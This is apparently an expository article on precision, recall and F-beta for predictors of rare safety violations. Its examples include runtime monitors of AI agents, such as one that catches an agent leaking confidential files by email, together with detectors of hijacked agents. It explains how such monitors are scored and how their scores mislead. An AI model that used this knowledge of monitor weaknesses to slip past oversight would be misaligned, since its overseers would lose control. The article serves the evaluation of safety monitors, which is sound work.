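# Precision, Recall and F-beta for Predictors of Rare Safety Violations

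## What is a violation predictor, and how are its warnings scored?

A violation predictor is a program that monitors a running system and warns when a violation, meaning a breach of a stated safety rule, is likely within a set time or number of steps. The system may be an aircraft taxiing along a runway, a household robot, or an AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks by using software tools).

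Engineers judge such a program by comparing its warnings with what happened next, and they usually summarize the comparison in a few scores. Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by a violation. Recall is the share of violations that had a warning before them. F-beta combines the two into one number. These scores are easy to calculate but harder to interpret, partly because violations usually make up a small share of the data and because F-beta began as a score for searching document collections.

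### From recent behaviour to a warning

A violation predictor takes recent data as input. For example, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, built a monitor for a taxiing aircraft whose steering relies on a neural network. The network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the runway's centreline, which must stay within 5 metres. The monitor takes in the network's latest estimates, fixed conditions of the run such as cloud cover, and the latest values of a "safety metric", which is the true distance from the centreline minus 5 metres. The metric is zero or more during a violation and negative otherwise.

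A forecasting model then predicts the metric for the next few seconds, and the monitor warns if the highest predicted value reaches zero. Suppose the aircraft is 3.2 metres off the line, so the metric is −1.8. If the predicted values for the next three seconds are −1.1, −0.3 and +0.4, the monitor warns now, while the aircraft is still within the rule. The shortest horizon Sharifi and colleagues considered was three seconds, because they took it as the minimum time a human needs to take over the controls.

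*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes a monitor that tracks three things about an AI agent: the most sensitive data it has read so far, the most powerful kind of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. The paper's standard example is an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails the summary to someone outside. Each step looks acceptable alone, but together they leak confidential data. Whenever the agent proposes an action, the monitor updates this record and converts it into one of five risk levels. It then uses data from earlier recorded runs to look up how probable a violation is within the next few steps for an agent at that level doing that type of task. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the monitor intervenes, for instance by blocking the action or pausing for a human's approval.

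Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PrefixGuard*, write the same scheme in general form, though for agents that fail at their task rather than agents that break safety rules. After step t the monitor has the run so far, τ<sub>:t</sub>, and computes a risk score

r<sub>t</sub> = f<sub>H</sub>(τ<sub>:t</sub>), a number between 0 and 1,

which estimates the probability that the run ends in failure within H further steps. The warning goes out when r<sub>t</sub> first reaches a threshold γ. H only fixes how far ahead the question reaches. It does not guarantee a warning that early: with H = 10 the score may still cross the threshold a single step before the end. The actual gap between warning and violation is the lead time.

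Some monitors instead estimate the probability of staying safe and raise an alert when it falls below a minimum. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. When the robot plans to leave, the monitor estimates a 0.86 probability of staying safe and raises an alert because the minimum is 0.9. This is equivalent to a violation probability of 0.14 against a maximum of 0.1.

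In all of these designs, the model produces the score, but a person chooses the threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the predictor catch more violations and raise more false alarms. A predictor therefore has one pair of precision and recall figures for each threshold, and a published pair describes it at the threshold its developers picked.

Prediction means estimating the chance of a violation before it happens, whereas detection means recognising one that has already happened. Huang and colleagues compare prediction to an aircraft's cockpit alarm and detection to its black box. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test set of 1,000 agent runs, calls the prediction task "predictive monitoring". A model sees only the opening steps of a run, which look harmless one by one, and must estimate how likely the run is to turn bad.

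Predicting a violation is usually harder than detecting one that has already happened. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) reports tests of both on groups of AI agents. Monitors that saw the log of the agent's action were right in nearly all of their warnings. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model that had only the information available before the action, was right in 72% of its warnings, and the paper's own method was right in 98%. Detectors' and predictors' scores shouldn't be ranked together, even when both are called precision.

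### The four counts

To score warnings, evaluators need to know what happened after each one. They use recorded or simulated runs in which nobody acted on the warnings, since otherwise a warning that made a pilot brake in time would go down as a false alarm. They divide the record into cases, for example windows of fixed length, and ask two yes-or-no questions about each case. Did the predictor warn? Did a violation follow? The answers sort every case into one of four boxes. The numbers here are invented, for 1,000 windows of taxiing:

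| | Violation followed | No violation followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | 40 true positives (TP) | 60 false alarms (FP) | 100 |
| **No warning** | 10 misses (FN) | 890 correct silences (TN) | 900 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The abbreviations stand for true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative. "Positive" refers to the violation, which can be confusing at first because a violation is a bad outcome.

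All the basic measures are fractions made from these four counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (π) | (TP + FN) / all cases | 50 / 1,000 = 0.05 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 930 / 1,000 = 0.93 |
| Precision (P) | TP / (TP + FP) | 40 / 100 = 0.40 |
| Recall (R) | TP / (TP + FN) | 40 / 50 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 60 / 950 ≈ 0.063 |

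Prevalence is the share of cases that are violations. It is 0.05 here and does not depend on the predictor. Accuracy is the share of all cases, with or without a warning, that the predictor got right. Precision divides the 40 violations that had a warning by the total number of warnings, and recall divides the same 40 by the total number of violations.

The false positive rate is the share of safe cases that drew a warning, and readers easily mistake it for the share of warnings that were wrong. In the example, the same 60 false alarms are 6.3% of the safe windows and 60% of the warnings. An operator who hears "a false positive rate of 6%" and expects six warnings in a hundred to be wrong will be off by a factor of nearly ten. The size of this gap varies with prevalence, because precision does. Terminology in the literature adds to the confusion. Huang and colleagues, for instance, use "false-alarm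 rate" for the share of successful runs that drew an alert, which is a false positive rate with whole runs as the cases.

Either precision or recall is easy to raise on its own. A predictor that warns in every window has a recall of 1, while one that warns only in the most blatant case will probably have a precision of 1 but miss nearly all violations. Evaluators therefore report both measures or combine them into one score.

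### F-beta, in two forms

The usual combination is F-beta. In terms of precision and recall it is

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

where β is a positive number that the evaluator chooses; values above 1 favour recall. Replacing P with TP / (TP + FP) and R with TP / (TP + FN), and cancelling what the top and bottom have in common, gives a second form that needs only the counts:

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × TP / ((1 + β²) × TP + β² × FN + FP)

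This second form appears in the documentation for *sklearn.metrics.fbeta_score*, a function in the Python machine learning library scikit-learn. The score runs from 0 to 1.

With β = 1 the result is F1, which weights precision and recall equally. For the taxiing example, the first form gives 2 × 0.40 × 0.80 / (0.40 + 0.80) = 0.64 / 1.20 ≈ 0.53, and the second gives 2 × 40 / (2 × 40 + 10 + 60) = 80 / 150 ≈ 0.53.

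Neither calculation uses the 890 correct silences, or true negatives. A University of Cambridge lecture on document search gives an example with 20 true positives, 40 false positives, 60 misses and 1,000,000 true negatives. F1 is 40 / 140, or about 0.29, and it would be the same with a thousand true negatives or none.

If a test contains no violations and the predictor never warns, every case is a correct silence and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. By default, scikit-learn returns a score of 0 with a caution that the measure is undefined, so a predictor that made no mistakes can appear in a results file with the worst possible score.

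### Why a harmonic mean

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals. F-beta does the same with unequal weights. An ordinary average would be simpler, but it can give a useless predictor a passable score. For example, if 2% of the windows in a test lead to a violation, a predictor that warns in every window has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.02. The ordinary average of the two is 0.51. Their reciprocals are 1 and 50, which average 25.5, so F1 is 1 / 25.5, or about 0.04.

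Manning, Raghavan and Schütze make the same argument about search engines in their textbook, which is on the Stanford NLP Group's site. If one document in 10,000 is relevant, returning the whole collection scores 50% on the ordinary average of precision and recall, but 0.02% on their harmonic mean.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can never exceed twice the smaller of the two. A high F1 therefore requires both to be reasonably high. With precision at 0.02, for example, F1 stays below 0.04 however high the recall is.

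### Origin in document search

The measure comes from C. J. van Rijsbergen's work on information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in large collections. *Evaluation*, a chapter of the 1979 textbook *Information Retrieval*, compares the set of documents relevant to a query with the set that the system retrieved. Van Rijsbergen defined the mismatch between them, E, as the number of documents in exactly one of the sets divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes. Today's F1 is 1 − E.

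The same picture works for warnings. In the taxiing example one set holds the 50 windows with violations and the other the 100 windows with warnings. The 10 misses and 60 false alarms lie in only one set, so E = 70 / 150 ≈ 0.47, and 1 − 0.47 gives the 0.53 from before. The general version is

E = 1 − 1 / (α/P + (1 − α)/R), with α = 1 / (β² + 1),

and F-beta is again 1 − E. The letter F came later. It seems to date from a 1992 conference on extracting information from text, and the usual story is that somebody borrowed it by mistake from a different function in the book.

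In the chapter, which reuses a derivation from a 1974 paper, Van Rijsbergen sets out conditions that a sensible ranking of precision and recall pairs might satisfy and shows that E satisfies them. He does not present the formula as the only correct way to combine the two numbers. He concedes that no pair is better than another in an absolute sense and that a critic may challenge any of the conditions. One condition is diminishing returns, meaning that a user who gives up a unit of precision for a unit of recall may refuse to make the same trade again. An ordinary average fails this condition because it always allows the trade at the same rate.

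In document search, as in safety monitoring, the cases of interest are rare. Manning and colleagues say that normally over 99.9% of a collection is irrelevant. Someone looking for a few papers doesn't benefit from knowing how many millions of documents the system correctly left out, so a score that ignores true negatives suits them well.

F1 suits the operator of an aircraft less well. Sixty false alarms spread over a year of taxiing are a minor nuisance, but after sixty in one afternoon the operator will probably switch the monitor off. F1 is the same in both cases if the numbers of true positives and misses are the same. Christen, Hand and Kirielle (2024), in *A Review of the F-Measure*, point out that different measures can lead to very different choices of classifier, so the measure should match the objective.

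## What happens to accuracy, precision and F-beta as violations become rarer?

The taxiing example had 50 violations in 1,000 windows, a prevalence of 5%. Prevalence may be far higher than that in a test set and far lower in everyday operation. If a predictor moves from the test set to everyday operation, its precision and F-beta can fall sharply, and its accuracy may rise, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same.

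### The formula for precision

If a predictor with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.02 is run on 1,000 violations and 1,000 safe windows, it warns before 900 of the violations and in 20 of the safe windows. So 900 of its 920 warnings are right, a precision of 0.98.

If we keep the 1,000 violations and add safe windows of the same kind until there are 99,000, the predictor still catches 900 violations but now raises 1,980 false alarms (2% of 99,000). Precision drops to 900 / 2,880, or 0.31, although the predictor has not changed.

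Recall does not change as violations become rarer, because its formula, TP / (TP + FN), involves only the windows with violations. The false positive rate does not change either, because it involves only the safe windows, and adding more of them increases false alarms and true negatives in the same proportion. Precision depends on the relative size of the two groups, because it divides true positives, which come from the windows with violations, by a total that includes false alarms, which come from the safe windows.

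For N cases with prevalence π, there are πN violations and (1 − π)N safe cases. The predictor produces RπN true positives and FPR × (1 − π)N false alarms, where R is recall and FPR the false positive rate. Dividing the true positives by all warnings cancels N and leaves

precision = Rπ / (Rπ + FPR(1 − π)).

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, get the same formula from Bayes' theorem, the rule that converts the probability of a warning given a violation into the probability of a violation given a warning. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, takes the next step and substitutes it into F-beta. In the notation used here, the result is

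F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)R / (R + β² + FPR × (1 − π)/π).

The fraction (1 − π)/π is the number of safe cases per violation. It is 1 at a prevalence of 50%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. Because the fraction appears only in the denominator of F-beta, the score falls towards zero as violations become rarer, unless the predictor never raises a false alarm.

Both formulas assume that only the proportion of violations changes. Suppose an airport has fewer violations because it has stopped taxiing in fog. Its safe windows are now clear-weather windows, and the predictor's false positive rate on those is probably different. Someone would have to measure the new rate before using the formulas.

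### One predictor at four prevalences

The table follows the predictor with recall 0.90 and false positive rate 0.02 through four prevalences.

| Prevalence | 50% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe windows per violation | 1 | 9 | 99 | 999 |
| Recall | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| F1 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
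| F3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Precision falls fairly little as prevalence drops from 50% to 10%. It falls much faster once false alarms start to outnumber true positives. Between 1% and 0.1% prevalence, precision falls by a factor of seven, and for still rarer violations each tenfold drop in prevalence cuts it almost tenfold.

F3 falls proportionally more slowly than F1 as violations become rarer. Without any false alarms, this predictor would have an F1 of 0.95 and an F3 of 0.91. F1 drops to half that value at 95 safe windows per violation, and F3 at 495. The denominator includes β², which is 1 for F1 and 9 for F3, so the term that grows with rarity makes up a smaller share of the denominator for F3. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives an equivalent formula but adds that imbalance lowers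 the score "especially when β emphasizes recall". That is backwards in proportional terms, because a larger β makes the score fall less.

Rarity can also change which of two predictors has the higher F-beta. Brabec and colleagues plot the F1 of two classifiers against prevalence and show the curves crossing. The same happens when the predictor in the table is compared with a more cautious one that has a recall of only 0.60 but a false positive rate of 0.002. The original predictor has the higher F1 at 50% prevalence (0.94 versus 0.75), but the cautious one has the higher F1 at 1% (0.67 versus 0.46). The ranking reverses at a prevalence of about 3.3% for F1 and about 0.4% for F3. As Brabec and colleagues point out, this lets a developer pick the class mix at which their own method scores higher.

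### Accuracy and the never-warn baseline

Accuracy moves the other way in the table, from 0.94 up to 0.98. In terms of the same quantities,

accuracy = Rπ + (1 − FPR)(1 − π),

which is an average of how well the predictor does on violations (0.90) and on safe cases (0.98), weighted by how common each is. As violations disappear from the data, the average drifts towards 0.98. The predictor hasn't improved. The test just has a larger share of the cases that were easy for it.

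A program that never warns gets every safe case right and every violation wrong, so its accuracy is 1 − π. At 1% prevalence that is 0.99, compared with 0.979 for the predictor, so an operator who judged by accuracy alone would switch the predictor off. This is the accuracy paradox. In 10,000 windows with 100 violations, the predictor makes 208 errors (10 misses and 198 false alarms), while the never-warn program makes 100, all misses. The never-warn program has higher accuracy because accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, which would be appropriate only if an aircraft leaving its lane without warning were no worse than a false alarm.

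When its precision is below one half, a predictor is less accurate than one that never warns, however many violations it catches. Its warnings turn some misses into true positives and some true negatives into false alarms, and accuracy falls if the false alarms outnumber the true positives. This predictor breaks even at 45 safe windows per violation, a prevalence of about 2.2%.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also warns that when safe records dominate, a monitor of AI agents can miss much of the risk and still have high accuracy because of its correct negatives. Correct negatives can't inflate F-beta in this way. A program that never warns has no true positives, so its F-beta is 0 in any test that contains a violation.

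### The always-warn baseline

F-beta has a trivial competitor of its own, a program that warns on every case. Its recall is 1. Its precision equals the prevalence, because the warnings are simply all the cases. Putting R = 1 and P = π into the definition of F-beta gives

always-warn F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²)π / (1 + β²π).

*Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) derives this value and calls any system that scores below it "ineffective". Here is the value next to the predictor from the earlier table.

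| Prevalence | F1, always-warn | F1, predictor | F3, always-warn | F3, predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.938 | 0.909 | 0.907 |
| 10% | 0.182 | 0.865 | 0.526 | 0.893 |
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.464 | 0.092 | 0.758 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 0.301 |

In the top row, the always-warn program has a slightly higher F3 than the predictor (0.909 against 0.907), even though the predictor catches 90% of violations and raises false alarms in only 2% of safe windows. In the bottom row, the predictor's F3 is only 0.30, but that is about 30 times the always-warn program's score.

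So an F3 score can't be interpreted without the prevalence. The predictor's score of 0.76 is respectable at 1% prevalence, but a program that warns about everything would get the same score on a test where 24% of the cases were violations.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of programs that look for compromised or malfunctioning AI agents. In the test sets that included both normal samples and attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up between 16.5% and 86.3% of the samples. A predictor that always warns would have an F1 of 0.28 at the low end and 0.93 at the high end. An F1 of 0.90 would therefore be a strong result at the low end but worse than always warning at the high end.

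The baseline can also help explain a puzzling result in *PreAct-Bench*, which tests whether models can foresee that an agent's run will turn bad. The benchmark pairs each bad run with a harmless one, so its prevalence is 50% and always warning gives an F1 of 0.667 to three decimals. One small model, Qwen3-0.6B-Instruct, has that same F1 in all five subject areas, most likely because it answers "unethical" every time or almost every time.

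Three guardrail models, which are trained to flag unsafe text, average between 0.18 and 0.26 on the same test. By Ferrer's rule they are ineffective, and the small model that probably flags everything scores higher. But a score below the baseline doesn't prove that a model's warnings are worthless. A guardrail that flagged 15% of the bad runs and none of the good ones would have an F1 of 0.26, yet every warning would be correct. At a prevalence of 50%, F1 heavily penalizes a model for flagging so few runs. It would be safer to take Ferrer's rule to mean only that a model below the baseline would have scored higher if it had flagged every run.

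Always predicting the positive class inflates F1 most when that class is common. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, describes language-processing systems that had to decide whether "water" was a noun or a verb, when it is a noun about 90% of the time. Systems that always guessed "noun" had 100% recall and 90% precision, hence an F1 of 0.95, and Powers found that developers could raise their scores by replacing real analysis with this sort of guess. A predictor that always warns gains little F1 when violations are rare, but gains more on test sets that are balanced or rich in violations.

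### The base-rate fallacy

People tend to judge a warning by how good the predictor is and forget how rare the event is. This is the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. If the disease affects one person in 10,000, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it.

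The answer is less surprising if we count people. Among a million people, 100 are sick, and 99 of those test positive. Of the 999,900 healthy people, 1%, or 9,999, also test positive. So there are roughly a hundred false positives for each true one.

Axelsson then works through an imaginary computer network that logs a million records a day and has two break-ins in that time, each leaving traces in ten records, so the prevalence is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusive record needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Lowering its recall to 0.70 at that false positive rate reduces the share of genuine alarms only to 58%. With a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which most engineers would consider excellent, about 2% of alarms are genuine even with perfect recall.

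Precision depends mainly on the false positive rate for safety violations too. At 1% prevalence, the predictor in the tables has a precision of 0.31. Raising its recall from 0.90 to 1 would lift precision only to 0.34, whereas halving its false positive rate would lift precision to 0.48. For half the warnings to be correct at 0.1% prevalence, the false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to 0.09%.

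When violations are rare, a predictor can classify about 99% of both positive and negative cases correctly and still have low precision. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained to predict crashes in two simulated control tasks, with the aim of achieving both high precision and high recall. In the lunar lander task, the final model correctly identified 99.18% of positive cases and 99.06% of negative ones. The paper reports more than 10,000 safe cases per crash. For every 10,000 safe cases, a false positive rate of 0.94% produces 94 false alarms, with at most one crash to catch, so precision is about 1%. In the walking robot task, the model identified 93.09% of positives and 91.66% of negatives, which gives a precision of about 0.1% at the same imbalance.

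The model can still be useful, because a crash is about a hundred times as likely after one of the lander warnings as on average. A stricter threshold would raise precision but lower recall somewhat. When crashes are this rare, though, a model can classify 99% of negatives correctly and still have low precision.

The fallacy also works in reverse, making a predictor's silences seem more impressive than they are. At 0.1% prevalence, only about one in 9,800 silences from the predictor in the tables comes before a violation, but the rate would be only one in 1,000 for a program that never warns. Silence is nearly always right when violations are rare, so the reliability a developer advertises for a predictor's silences mostly reflects that rarity.

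Axelsson had no experiments from computer security on how many false alarms people will tolerate, and borrowed from studies of power stations, paper mills and other industrial plants. Those studies suggested that most operators lose faith in a device well before half of its alarms are false. The exact tolerance surely depends on how much time or money a check takes and how bad a miss would be, but a precision of 0.043, or about 23 warnings for each correct one, is a lot to expect anyone to tolerate.

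### Finley's tornado forecasts

All of this came up in a dispute about tornado forecasts, which Murphy (1996) recounts in *The Finley Affair*. In July 1884, John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published the results of an experiment in tornado forecasting. From March to May, he had forecast whether conditions were favourable to tornadoes in each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually for eight hours at a time. His paper reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which was generally above 95%. Murphy pools the results into one table.

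| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tornado forecast** | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| **No tornado forecast** | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| **Total** | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, an accuracy of 96.6%. G. K. Gilbert replied that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%.

Gilbert was right about accuracy, which also failed to show what was good about Finley's forecasts. Their precision was 28 / 100 = 0.28 and their recall was 28 / 51 ≈ 0.55, giving an F1 of 56 / 151 ≈ 0.37 and an F3 of 280 / 559 ≈ 0.50. At the prevalence of 1.8%, always forecasting a tornado would score 0.04 on F1 and 0.16 on F3. A tornado was about 15 times as likely after one of Finley's tornado forecasts as in an average period. The true precision may have been slightly higher, since Finley's network of about 800 reporting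 stations was too thin to catch every tornado, and some of the 72 false alarms may have been unreported tornadoes.

The example is now standard in weather forecasting, but people can still misread it. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a teaching page on forecast verification, calculates an odds ratio of about 45 and interprets it as odds of 45 to 1 that a tornado forecast would be a hit. The table gives those odds as 28 to 72. The odds ratio is the odds of a tornado after a tornado forecast (28 to 72) divided by the odds after a no-tornado forecast (23 to 2,680). It is a good measure of how much the forecasts separated the two situations, but treating it as the odds that a tornado forecast would be right is the base-rate fallacy again.

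Gilbert proposed two replacements for accuracy. One, the "ratio of verification", divides the hits by all the occasions on which a tornado was forecast or occurred, 28 / 123 ≈ 0.228. It ignores correct no-tornado forecasts, as F1 does. The ratio always equals F1 / (2 − F1), so it ranks forecasters in the same order as F1. Gilbert recognized its weakness, which is that it is larger for common events than for rare ones. For the no-tornado forecasts in the same table, it is 0.966.

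Gilbert tried to correct for lucky hits with his "ratio of success". On average, 100 random tornado forecasts would produce 100 × 51 / 2,803 ≈ 1.8 hits. Subtracting 1.8 from the numerator and denominator lowers the ratio from 28 / 123 ≈ 0.228 to 26.2 / 121.2 ≈ 0.216. The correction is small because random forecasts seldom hit a rare event.

The philosopher C. S. Peirce took a different route that November. Imagine that a fraction i of the forecasts comes from an infallible forecaster and the rest from someone guessing at random, who says "tornado" with some probability q whatever the weather. Recall is then i + (1 − i)q, and the false positive rate is (1 − i)q. Subtracting one from the other leaves

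i = recall − false positive rate.

Finley's forecasts score 0.549 − 0.026 = 0.523 on Peirce's measure. Always forecasting a tornado scores 1 − 1 = 0, and never forecasting one scores 0 − 0 = 0. Prevalence doesn't affect either term, so it doesn't affect the measure.

### Is dependence on prevalence a defect?

In an earlier paper, *Evaluation: From Precision, Recall and F-Measure to ROC, Informedness, Markedness & Correlation*, Powers argues roughly that precision is a bad measure because, unlike Peirce's measure, it changes with prevalence. Prevalence is a fact about the population that the experimenter doesn't control, so Powers wants a measure that doesn't vary with it, and regards precision, F-measure and accuracy as biased because they do. Powers prefers "informedness", which in the two-class case is Peirce's recall minus false positive rate under a new name. A system with lower informedness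 can still score better on any of the usual measures.

The difficulty with this argument is that staff have to check every warning, and the share of warnings that are right depends on prevalence. Suppose two airports each score 1,000 windows a day with the predictor from the tables. At the first, 1% of windows lead to a violation, and staff receive about 29 warnings a day, of which 9 are right. At the second, the prevalence is 0.1%, and staff receive about 21 warnings, of which roughly one is right. The second team checks nearly three quarters as many warnings but catches only about a tenth as many violations. Informedness is 0.88 at both airports, so it doesn't reflect this difference, but precision does, falling from 0.31 at the first to 0.04 at the second.

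Precision should depend on how common violations are. The share of warnings that are correct differs between the two airports, so a measure of that share that gave the same value for both would be wrong about at least one of them. Informedness measures how well the predictor distinguishes violations from safe cases, which matters when choosing between designs, but it doesn't show whether people will still heed the alarm after a month.

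Powers's objection is much stronger when people compare scores across datasets. The tables show that the same predictor can have an F3 of 0.89 at 10% prevalence and 0.76 at 1%, so a gap of that size between two laboratories does not necessarily mean that one has the better predictor. Ferrer goes further and argues that F-beta values from datasets with different prevalences should not be compared at all, because changing the prevalence changes the weight of each type of error and so in effect changes the measure. Brabec and colleagues recommend stating the class ratio with every result and plotting scores against prevalence where possible, which is sensible and takes little effort. If a developer also publishes recall and the false positive rate, readers can convert the score to their own prevalence, provided the cases are similar.

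That proviso matters for informedness too. Abbasi and colleagues tested a simple detector of hijacked AI agents that flagged 77.1% of attacked runs, 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs, and 38.7% of "hard negatives", a separate group of unattacked runs. If attacks make up 2% of runs, the detector's precision is 0.117 when all the safe runs are ordinary and 0.039 when all are hard negatives. Informedness also falls, from 0.65 to 0.38, even though prevalence is the same in both cases.

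## How does beta weight recall over precision?

Two developers with the same predictors and the same test can disagree about which predictor is best because one scores with F1 and the other with F3. The weight of recall relative to precision, as most people understand it, is closer to β² than to β. The usual explanation, that recall counts β times as much as precision, is true only under a special definition of importance.

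### Van Rijsbergen's definition

Van Rijsbergen wanted a score for a user who "attaches ß times as much importance to recall as precision". In *Information Retrieval*, he defined β as the ratio of recall to precision at which a small gain in recall is worth exactly as much to the user as an equal gain in precision. Returns diminish, so a user who cares a lot about recall will prefer more of it even when it is already well ahead of precision. With β = 2, the two gains are worth the same when recall is twice precision, for instance at 0.80 and 0.40.

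The formula follows from the partial derivatives of F-beta, which give the change in the score per unit change in precision or in recall:

∂F/∂P = (1 + β²) × R² / (β²P + R)²

∂F/∂R = (1 + β²) × β²P² / (β²P + R)²

The partial derivatives of F-beta with respect to precision (P) and recall (R) differ only in the factors R² and β²P², so they are equal when R² = β²P², or R/P = β. The book prints this condition as P/R = β, but that must be a slip, because its own formula gives R/P = β. Baeldung, a tutorial site, states the condition correctly.

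The taxiing example from the first section is at this point for β = 2, with a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.80. Its F2 is 0.667, and adding 0.01 to either precision or recall raises it to 0.672. Under F1, a gain in precision raises the score four times as much as the same gain in recall. Under F3, a gain in recall raises the score 2.25 times as much as the same gain in precision.

### "Twice as important"

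The scikit-learn documentation describes β as the ratio of recall importance to precision importance, with β = 2 making recall "twice as important". A point of recall usually doesn't count double, though a reader who doesn't know van Rijsbergen's definition will probably interpret the description that way. A small gain in recall is worth β²P²/R² times the same gain in precision, which is the derivative of F-beta with respect to recall divided by its derivative with respect to precision. If precision and recall are equal, that ratio is β², or 4 for F2 and 9 for F3. With both at 0.50, one more point of recall adds 0.008 to F2 and one more point of precision adds 0.002.

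β is also squared in the weights of the harmonic mean. In the general version of van Rijsbergen's formula, given in the first section, 1/P has weight α = 1/(1 + β²) and 1/R has the remaining weight, β²/(1 + β²).

| | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of precision, 1/(1 + β²) | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Weight of recall, β²/(1 + β²) | 50% | 80% | 90% |

Someone who wanted recall to carry twice the weight of precision would need β = √2, about 1.41.

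These percentages apply to the reciprocals of precision and recall, not to precision and recall themselves. Christen and colleagues point out that F-beta can also be written as an ordinary weighted average of precision and recall, in which recall's weight is β²P / (β²P + R) and so depends on the predictor's results as well as on β. For the predictor in the previous section, with its recall of 0.90, F3 gives recall a weight of 89% at 10% prevalence, 76% at 1% and only 30% at 0.1%. At 0.1% prevalence, precision is so low that it dominates the score, despite recall's nominal weight of 90%.

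### Two predictors that change places

Suppose a test contains 100 violations. Predictor A issues 75 warnings, of which 60 are right. Predictor B issues 225, of which 90 are right.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Predictor A** | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| **Predictor B** | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.80 |

A scores clearly higher on F1, B scores clearly higher on F3, and they tie at 0.65 when β = 1.5. Neither result is more correct. B catches 30 more violations but raises 120 more false alarms, and whether that is a good exchange depends on the consequences of a miss and a false alarm at the airport in question. The developer decides this by choosing β, even without having thought about those consequences.

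### When one more warning raises the score

β also determines how readily a predictor should warn if its developers want the highest possible score. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2012), in *Optimizing F-Measures*, write F-beta in a form that makes this easy to see. With V for the number of violations in the test and W for the number of warnings, it is

F<sub>β</sub> = (1 + β²) × TP / (β²V + W).

Suppose the predictor issues one more warning, which has probability q of being right. V stays the same, W goes up by 1, and TP goes up by q on average. The top of the fraction therefore grows by (1 + β²)q and the bottom by 1. The fraction rises only if (1 + β²)q is larger than the fraction already is, just as a new exam mark raises a student's average only if it is above that average. So the extra warning helps only if

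q > F<sub>β</sub> / (1 + β²).

To maximise the score, a developer would start with the most likely violations and keep adding warnings in order of probability until the next one fails this test. The best threshold is therefore the best achievable F-beta divided by (1 + β²). Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, proved this for β = 1, where the best threshold is half the best F1, and noted that their results extend to other values of β. Ye and colleagues proved, for every β, that no classifier beats one that puts a threshold on the true probability. *Does quantification without adjustments work?* (2016) gives a short version of the argument. For a given number of warnings, the denominator of F-beta is fixed, so a predictor does best by issuing those warnings for the most likely cases.

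In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 windows lead to a violation. The predictor gives 10 windows a violation probability of 0.80, 20 windows 0.50, 50 windows 0.20, 150 windows 0.08, and the other 770 about 0.013. The probabilities are calibrated, meaning that, for example, a fifth of the windows rated 0.20 lead to a violation.

| Warn at or above | Warnings | Right | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
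| 0.80 | 10 | 8 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 30 | 18 | **0.45** | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 0.20 | 80 | 28 | 0.43 | **0.50** | 0.53 |
| 0.08 | 230 | 40 | 0.29 | 0.47 | **0.59** |
| 0.013 (every window) | 1,000 | 50 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.34 |

The best F1 is 0.45, so the threshold for F1 is 0.45 / 2 = 0.225, which narrowly excludes the windows rated 0.20. For F2 the threshold is 0.50 / 5 = 0.10. For F3 it is 0.59 / 10 = 0.059, which includes the windows rated 0.08. With the same model and data, maximizing F3 results in 230 warnings and maximizing F1 results in 30.

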